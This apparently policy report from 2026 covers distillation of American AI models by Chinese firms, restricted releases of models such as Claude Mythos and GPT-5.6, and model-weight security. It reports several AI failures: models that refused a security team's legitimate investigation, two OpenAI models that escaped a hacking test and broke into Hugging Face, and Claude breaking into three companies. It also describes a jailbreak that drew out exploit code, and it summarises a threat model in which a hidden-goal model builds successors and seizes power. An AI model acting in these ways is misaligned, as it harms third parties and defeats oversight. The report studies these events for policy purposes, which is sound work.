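On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun, and said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also reported that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable model on general release when K3 came out.

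| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June | A restriction on access to Fable 5 begins |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's own deadline for publishing K3's weights |

The two releases were 37 days apart. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) dates the restriction to two days after Anthropic's letter, and it probably made answers harder to collect for part of that time. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch would normally take longer than 37 days, so Moonshot must have built most of K3 before Fable 5 was available. Fable 5's answers could have gone into the last stage of training, which needs much less data. If the agencies are right, a public model's lead may last only weeks against a rival whose own strong model is nearly finished.

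Kimi K3 came close to matching Fable 5 overall. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in a blind test preferred K3 to Fable 5 and every other leading American model for front-end coding, meaning the parts of a website that users see. But Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and Fable 5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

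The agencies gave no figure for how much Fable 5 data Moonshot used. They also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. This possible error doesn't refute the finding about K3, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

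### How China and the companies replied

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the allegations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter, according to Euronext.

The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy dismissed an April White House memo making similar accusations as "pure slander". On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

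The spokesperson also argued that the very short interval between American and Chinese releases was a reason to doubt the charge. That is a fair objection to the idea that Moonshot copied all of K3 from Fable 5, but a weak one to the narrower claim about the last stage of training, since MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new model.

The countercharge is partly right. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that every AI lab uses distillation and that American labs distil Chinese models too. But the Chinese models he refers to have public weights, which anyone can download without opening a false account. Fedasiuk would punish the fraud but not ban distillation, because he argues that a ban would be unenforceable when any customer who has a model's answers can turn them into training data.

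### Why a narrowing gap proves little

By SCSP's estimates, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points on the Epoch index in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. The security agencies say the distillation campaigns began by late 2024, so the lead tripled while they were under way. It might have grown more without them. SCSP concludes that Chinese companies' own progress can't be separated from what they gained by distillation using benchmark scores alone.

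Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and he credits Moonshot with its own work on getting many AI agents to cooperate. Some critics quoted by MarketWatch suspect instead that Chinese companies train their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make scores converge even if the models were not equally useful. K3's success in front-end coding also suggests more than imitation, since a model that only copied Fable 5's answers would be unlikely to write websites that developers preferred to Fable 5's.

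The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Traces like these could show that a Chinese model's training data included answers from American models, but not how much those answers had improved it. People also post such answers on the internet, where any company might collect them.

The best test would be to train K3 with and without Fable 5's answers, but only Moonshot could do that. The next best is to see what happens when a company loses access to such answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. An unnamed source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. On 23 November, though, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says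 performs as well as others three or four times the size. This is weak evidence, but it fits Fedasiuk's prediction that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without halting it.

### Limiting who can ask

Anthropic's regional ban on selling access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, applies to honest users as well as distillers. Distillers can still buy access through resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The ban makes access more expensive and gives Anthropic grounds to close the accounts, but it probably hurts an ordinary programmer in Shanghai more than a company that can afford an intermediary.

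Identity checks can let honest customers in while keeping some fraudulent ones out. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. But a student or a two-person company may have less paperwork than a bank. Anthropic's February announcement doesn't include figures on honest applicants whom the checks delayed or turned away.

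The most restrictive option is to offer a model only to selected organisations. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and The Next Web reports that all the distillation campaigns Anthropic identified targeted its generally available models. A company with a short list of known customers can trace unusual requests more easily. However, Anthropic may have missed a careful campaign, and restricting access prevents everyone else from using the model.

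### Limiting what the answers reveal

Hiding a model's reasoning lets everyone keep using the model, but its output tells them less. A programmer who sees only a summary of the reasoning will have more trouble working out where the model went wrong. Anthropic has also stopped newer API accounts from editing the record of earlier exchanges with some of its models, which blocks one way to extract hidden reasoning. According to EconoTimes, some developers had to update their software as a result.

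The security agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. A company that does this secretly could harm an honest customer it suspects by mistake. The customer may never find out that an answer was slightly worse, whereas a refusal would let them complain or go elsewhere.

Anthropic said that, without telling users, it had made Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). It estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but said that its measures against distillation would be visible.

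### Catching distillers

Imperfect detection limits deployment because it blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that look for suspicious requests, and says they wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, that could mean almost 10,000 mistakes. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for certain blocked requests to discourage repeated attempts, so it may charge some honest customers for requests it blocked by mistake.

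Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. This early estimate can cover only the distillation that Anthropic recognises. The remaining data could still be useful. The same reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left between 1.5 million and 15 million, and the upper figure is more than MiniMax's whole campaign. Distillers may also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, a practice that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

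These defences also cost the company money, because distillers pay for their answers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing to serve them, and 许 puts their traffic at trillions of tokens. A competitor that does nothing keeps its revenue from distillers and may also attract those Anthropic has turned away.

Sharing warnings would help companies detect distillation, since a distiller who spreads requests across several companies may not look suspicious to any one of them. The security agencies recommend it, and Anthropic already passes technical details to other labs and cloud providers. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to clarify how far antitrust law allows American labs to share such information, according to RANE (2026). If companies restrict access based on a warning without checking it, one mistaken report could shut an honest customer out of several services.

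## How have companies and governments limited access to AI models?

Most defences against distillation leave a model available to the public. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and temporarily kept new models from the public, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. The main reason given each time was that users might carry out cyberattacks with the models, not that a rival might steal them. These cases show how restricted release works in practice, but only indirectly indicate whether it prevents theft.

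| Restricted item | Dates in 2026 | Who had access | Main reason given | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Cyberattacks by users | Public release of a safeguarded successor on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | No customers | Users bypassing its safeguards | A new safeguard and promises to the government |
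| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | No customers, then some US organisations from 26 June | Same as Fable 5 | Same as Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | A small group of partners known to the government | Cyberattacks by users | Government testing and talks |
| Findings about cryptography | Announced 5 December | A limited group, and the US government | Attacks on widely used encryption | Still in force |

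### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and a programme, Project Glasswing, for the few outside organisations that could use the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

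The same skill would help an attacker, so Anthropic admitted only organisations that would use the model to repair important software. It named 11 of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and admitted more than 40 others. It also promised these organisations up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

Anthropic's announcement was about misuse and did not mention theft of the weights. Glasswing may have reduced the risk of theft a little, because a small group of users needs fewer working copies of the weights. But Anthropic limited where the model could run much less tightly than who could use it, since members could reach it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own API.

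By late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the Journal's unnamed sources were right, the government had a reason for keeping the group small that was unrelated to misuse or theft.

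The programme grew anyway, and on 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was about to join.

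Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. Its lead would soon end whatever it did, which in Axelrod's model is a reason to use an advantage quickly. Glasswing's members did so, finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and any repairs will last after rivals catch up. Checking and fixing what the model found was the slow part.

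Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the necessary safeguards, which needed to be both strong and precise. The safeguards it released were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic accepted that they would block many harmless requests.

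Versions with fewer safeguards stayed restricted. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

A handful of people began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a private online chat group that looks for information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web reports that they apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier models.

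One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

The group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported the breach two weeks later. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that they had access. They reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

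David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a breach was "bound to happen". By his count, only about 40 companies had access, but thousands of their employees probably did too. If 50 organisations each have 100 users, and each user has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a month, the chance of at least one breach that month is 39 per cent. With 200 such organisations, it rises to 86 per cent.

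But the person who helped this group get in worked for an Anthropic contractor, not for one of the companies on the list, so a shorter list would not have kept that person out. When a company that restricts a model counts who has access, it also has to include its own staff, its suppliers and everyone who maintains the systems where customers use the model.

The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. In the meantime, members could have saved the model's answers and used them for distillation. Lindner said that if a random online forum had gained access, China already had too. He offered no evidence, but the public knows about this group because its members showed a reporter what they could do, and a spy would have kept that access secret.

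Fortune had reported the model's existence before Anthropic launched it, after a security lapse exposed details in a publicly accessible database. Anyone planning to steal the model could have started preparing before Anthropic announced who would get access.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 has extra classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation or building frontier models. When a classifier detects one of these in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

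Anthropic had hidden its limits on help with building frontier models, but by 11 June it had replaced them with this visible switch to Opus. It said it was worried that such help would speed up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. The rule also holds back Anthropic's competitors, which makes it closer to a military restriction than the cyberattack rules are.

Because the classifiers are separate programs, someone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. The public release probably also exposed more copies of those weights to theft. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined state "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were prioritizing this.

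### The order to cut off foreign users

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

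The order restricting foreigners' access took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality.

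Anthropic said the department had given no specific details of its concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, also report that the government feared users could get around the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

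If these tests were fair, the order denied attackers very little, because they could have used the other models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. But the company named the models it tested, including a competitor's, which makes its claim easier to check.

The order's reported purpose was to prevent misuse, although it looks like a measure against theft or leakage because governments normally use export controls to keep technology from foreigners. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts as a foreign one. Barring foreign employees makes more sense as protection against theft, since staff may have access to a model's weights or know how the company built it. Neither Anthropic nor Wingrove and Metz describe theft as the government's concern.

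### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, mostly companies that defend networks or run infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government let Mythos 5 return first even though it had fewer safeguards, which was reasonable if the government trusted those organisations more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards to prevent misuse by the general public.

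The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic published mostly concern testing and misuse, but it also promised to work towards a shared security standard, which might help prevent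 theft.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The company argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. It thought governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical evidence.

It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft asks four questions:

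- How much more can the user do than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does the jailbreak help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first question. That helps Anthropic's case, but the question is worth asking before restricting any model.

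### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was unavailable, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

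On 26 June, OpenAI gave a small group of partners access through its API and Codex, its programming tool. Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved the partners, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. If officials could reject partners, they had some power over which businesses got a new tool before their competitors.

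OpenAI had tested the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI said such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for releasing Sol in stages.

OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 80 days earlier, so its lead on this kind of task was short. However, Sol was only one competitor, while Anthropic had forecast "many" in 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI released Sol with safeguards.

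During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission to proceed. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory federal licensing of new AI models.

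The request was voluntary, but OpenAI received it soon after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which probably made it harder to refuse. But Axios's source said that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline.

GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*), so outsiders can't tell how much safer the delay made the model. The delay could have done little to prevent theft, since the weights already existed.

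### Keeping discoveries about cryptography secret

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld knowledge rather than a model. They disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it.

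The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Anthropic does not keep all such research secret, as it had recently published other work on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of cryptography.

The aim was to prevent misuse, but for a discovery like this, that is almost the same as preventing theft. A company can put filters on a model or close a customer's account, but it has no such control over a person who has learned how to break a code. Limiting who sees the findings is therefore more important than limiting who can use a model remotely.

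The companies also tightened security around their most capable models, which is the most direct measure against theft in any of the year's main cases. Someone who stole a model that had found the weaknesses might be able to make it find them again without the companies' notes. Both companies are also adding safeguards to the models they sell and the ones their own staff use, to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

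Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Rivals can also learn from their announcement that there is something to find, much as German engineers learned from a captured magnetron that an idea they had neglected was worth pursuing. The companies could have avoided this by saying nothing, but then everyone else would have had less reason to replace the weak methods quickly.

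Mathematicians have already designed a replacement, post-quantum cryptography, to resist quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies said it does not share these weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems to it by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes this as a strong sign that disaster is not imminent. Outsiders can't check the claim while the findings stay secret. They also can't tell how long the secrecy needs to last, although the need for it should shrink as more systems switch away from the old encryption methods. Some of the danger could remain after that, because a spy who has already recorded messages protected by the old methods could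 decrypt them later.

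## What is lost when a powerful AI model is held back?

A company that withholds a powerful model from the public can usually keep using it internally. It loses some revenue, but customers, security teams and foreign allies go without the model, and outsiders have fewer chances to notice its faults. In 2026 several writers argued that this imbalance can make withholding a model more dangerous than releasing it.

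### Customers and security teams

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Quick Heal's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Businesses that had built software around Fable 5 then went 19 days without it. Many could have switched to another model, but only after retesting their software. There seem to be no public figures for Anthropic's lost revenue or its customers' lost working time.

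Customers cannot use Fable 5 for every request even when it is available. MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back* reports that Fable 5's safeguards pass high-risk requests to an older model in roughly 5 per cent of sessions.

Two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and other security specialists asked the government to lift it because it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). But they also said the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. If other models were nearly as good, defenders lost little by switching to them. Even so, a small difference in quality could matter more to defenders than to attackers, because defenders have to find every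 serious flaw and an attacker needs only one.

Nobody seems to have counted how many repairs the order delayed. Members of Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or roughly 180 a day. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days. At the earlier rate, and with no substitute for the model, a 14-day loss of access would have postponed the discovery of about 2,500 flaws. But members were already finding flaws faster than they could fix them, so the order probably delayed far fewer repairs.

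Safeguards can also leave defenders without help. In July, two OpenAI models got out of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that leading American models refused to help the company's security team investigate, apparently because the work looked like hacking. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

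### Allies

The June order cut off America's allies along with everyone else. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order showed allies that Washington could take a frontier model away from them overnight. RUSI expects this to push governments towards building their own models or relying on ones they can download. A group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

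This trend began before the order. Latin America's own model, Latam-GPT, dates from February, four months earlier, and Singapore's national programme was already building on Alibaba's Qwen. But the order gave governments a new reason to spend money on alternatives.

When the United States refused to sell Japan the F-22, Japan eventually bought another American fighter. But an ally that loses access to an American AI model can download a Chinese one the same day. The ally may end up with a slightly worse model, while the United States loses a customer and some influence.

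### Outside scrutiny

Once a model is public, millions of people try things that its testers did not think of. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* gives two early examples. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and tried to seduce others, and people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing.

A company can invite outside evaluators to test a model it withholds, but they depend on what the company lets them see. RUSI notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining the term, and that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

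Withheld models can also harm people who have never heard of them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own tests and found that Claude had broken into three real companies. Cain writes that two of the companies did not know until Anthropic told them. The first break-in was in April, and Anthropic disclosed all three at the end of July.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to both European regulators and the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. Companies may also take fewer precautions when only their own staff use a model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that companies have often not put internal safeguards in place.

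### The gap between internal and public models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently.

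Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart by METR to estimate the gap at Anthropic between the best internal model and the best public one. Between late February and late September 2026, the gap averaged about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 counting the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the gap would be wider if a small team had it earlier.

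Before the general release of OpenAI's Astra model, the head of Codex, the company's programming tool, called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that the model let his team bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression, but it suggests that a company that withholds a model can make up for part of the loss by using it internally to work faster.

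AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* explains why such a gap could be dangerous. Suppose a company uses a model internally to automate its AI research, and the model has goals that its developers did not intend. It could build a more capable successor with the same goals, and the successor could do the same, until one of them could take power from humans. Testing that last model before its public release would probably come too late, because it might be able to hide its goals or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. A few people at the company could also use this process to build a model that served only them.

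The essay illustrates the timing with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about AI development. In the scenario, an AI system builds a successor with the wrong goals in late 2027, and company and government leaders soon defer to it. The successor kills humanity in 2030, years after people lost the ability to stop it.

A wide gap also leaves everyone else less prepared. Public release shows people what AI can do, spreads its power more widely, and gives outside researchers better models to study. The author thinks a limited release, such as Project Glasswing, misses most of these benefits.

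The author therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. By this standard, Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Its staff began using the model on 24 February, 15 weeks before the public could use one of the same class. Laws that require safety checks only before public release could widen this gap, because a company can put off the checks by keeping a model internal.

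A model that hides its goals well enough to fool its developers may fool the public too. Public release would therefore help most in finding faults in earlier models, where ordinary users can still notice them, and much less once models can deceive experts.

### The author's doubts

The author calls the recommendation tentative and thinks the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it speeds up other developers' AI research. Rivals can use a public model to do research or train their own models on its answers, which accelerates AI development and shortens the leader's advantage. Safeguards that refuse to help with frontier AI research might reduce this problem. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback, but doesn't estimate the size of either.

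The other major doubt is about misuse. The author thinks that delaying release probably reduces the risk of misuse in the first weeks or months, has an unclear effect over the next few years, and is probably harmful after that. Early release gives defenders time to learn what a model can do, but this helps less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update. The author concedes that the best near-term protection might be to keep the gap wide, so that selected defenders always have better models than attackers.

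This last strategy resembles Glasswing. It would be expensive, and if a company later gave in and released everything at once, the public could face a sudden jump in capability.

### Release before internal research

In *Anthropic &amp; OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next one.

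A company could reasonably let trusted staff use a model while keeping it from the public, because a model may work honestly for its developers and still help a stranger build a weapon if he words his request cleverly. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch the model helping the stranger are also too weak to catch it sabotaging its successor's training. That is a good reply if the company relies on those monitors, but it does not show that the risks of misuse and sabotage are always equal.

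Without a rule, Patel expects the gap to grow. Before a public release, engineers have to build filters, prepare cloud services and train the model for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps the company's own research. As research speeds up, the company loses more progress for each month spent on this work, and each month's delay leaves the public further behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a waiting period that would not require the company to release the model. During this period, initially 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate comes from a model with wide uncertainty and assumes the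 rule would cover every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, which Lifland thinks would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept to it.

### Would withholding a model buy time?

People who favour keeping the best models from rivals argue that a lead gives developers time to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making models behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He wanted developers to slow down without giving up America's lead.

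tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, connect this lead to who can use American models. They ask how large the gap with China would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese models depend partly on China's own computers, researchers and data, but also on help from the United States, including smuggled chips, spying, distillation and the use of American models for research. tilmanr and Schaeffer think that distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to reduce. If they are right, each public release gives rivals another chance to catch up while American developers are working on safety.

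But withholding a model may not gain much time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that the best model with public weights was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models on 3 December. Withholding an American model for 15 weeks would set Chinese developers back by 15 weeks if they relied entirely on public American models, and not at all if they made all their progress themselves. Even 15 weeks is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, and Lifland believes developers need many years, which would require an agreement with China.

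*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than having better models. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more of these systems. If this is right, controls on chips would protect America's lead better than withholding models would, and the public would lose less.

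A longer lead improves safety only if the company uses it for safety work. OpenAI's Codex team used its months with Astra to bring products forward. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, but he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher, weighs the interests of people already alive, many of whom could die before AI helps to cure their diseases. Under many of the assumptions in his calculations, developers should move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. But AI Futures Notes considers the period of the pause particularly dangerous if the company keeps using the model for research.

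### Is strong security worth its cost?

Withholding a model gains little time if a rival steals it. Harjas (2026) points out in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a security start-up, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. If a rival stole a model that could automate AI research, American developers would have no lead left to use for safety work. The public would still lack access to the model, without the protection that withholding it was meant to provide.

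Companies have commercial reasons to spend too little on preventing theft. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that slowed its research by half to improve security would soon fall behind. If a theft never became public, much of the harm would fall on users and the country, and none on the company.

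Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, still thinks companies can protect the weights of their most important models without making everyone's work harder. He would not try to protect most algorithmic insights, because they leak too easily. He wants governments to help pay for the research needed to protect weights, so that no company bears the whole cost.

The security engineer Alec Muffett thinks that securing model weights is pointless. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, he compares weights to three things that owners or governments failed to control: the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films. He develops only the first comparison in detail.

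The American telephone company AT&T owned Unix, and from about 1975 it let universities have the source code under strict legal conditions. Researchers needed the code for their work, and many ignored the conditions and copied it. Remote access to a model avoids this problem. Muffett also says that Linux, a free alternative, finally made Unix a commodity in about 1995. This shows that a secret can lose its value when someone else makes a substitute, but not that guarding it is impossible.

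Cryptography is a better comparison for algorithmic insights than for weights. Governments struggled to control cryptographic methods because anyone could publish them in a journal or a book, but the private keys used with them have often stayed secret. Brundage gives the example of the keys that guarantee the identity of websites, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Weights are harder to protect than keys because they are much larger and have to run on many machines, but the example shows that billions of people can use a system without seeing its most valuable secret.

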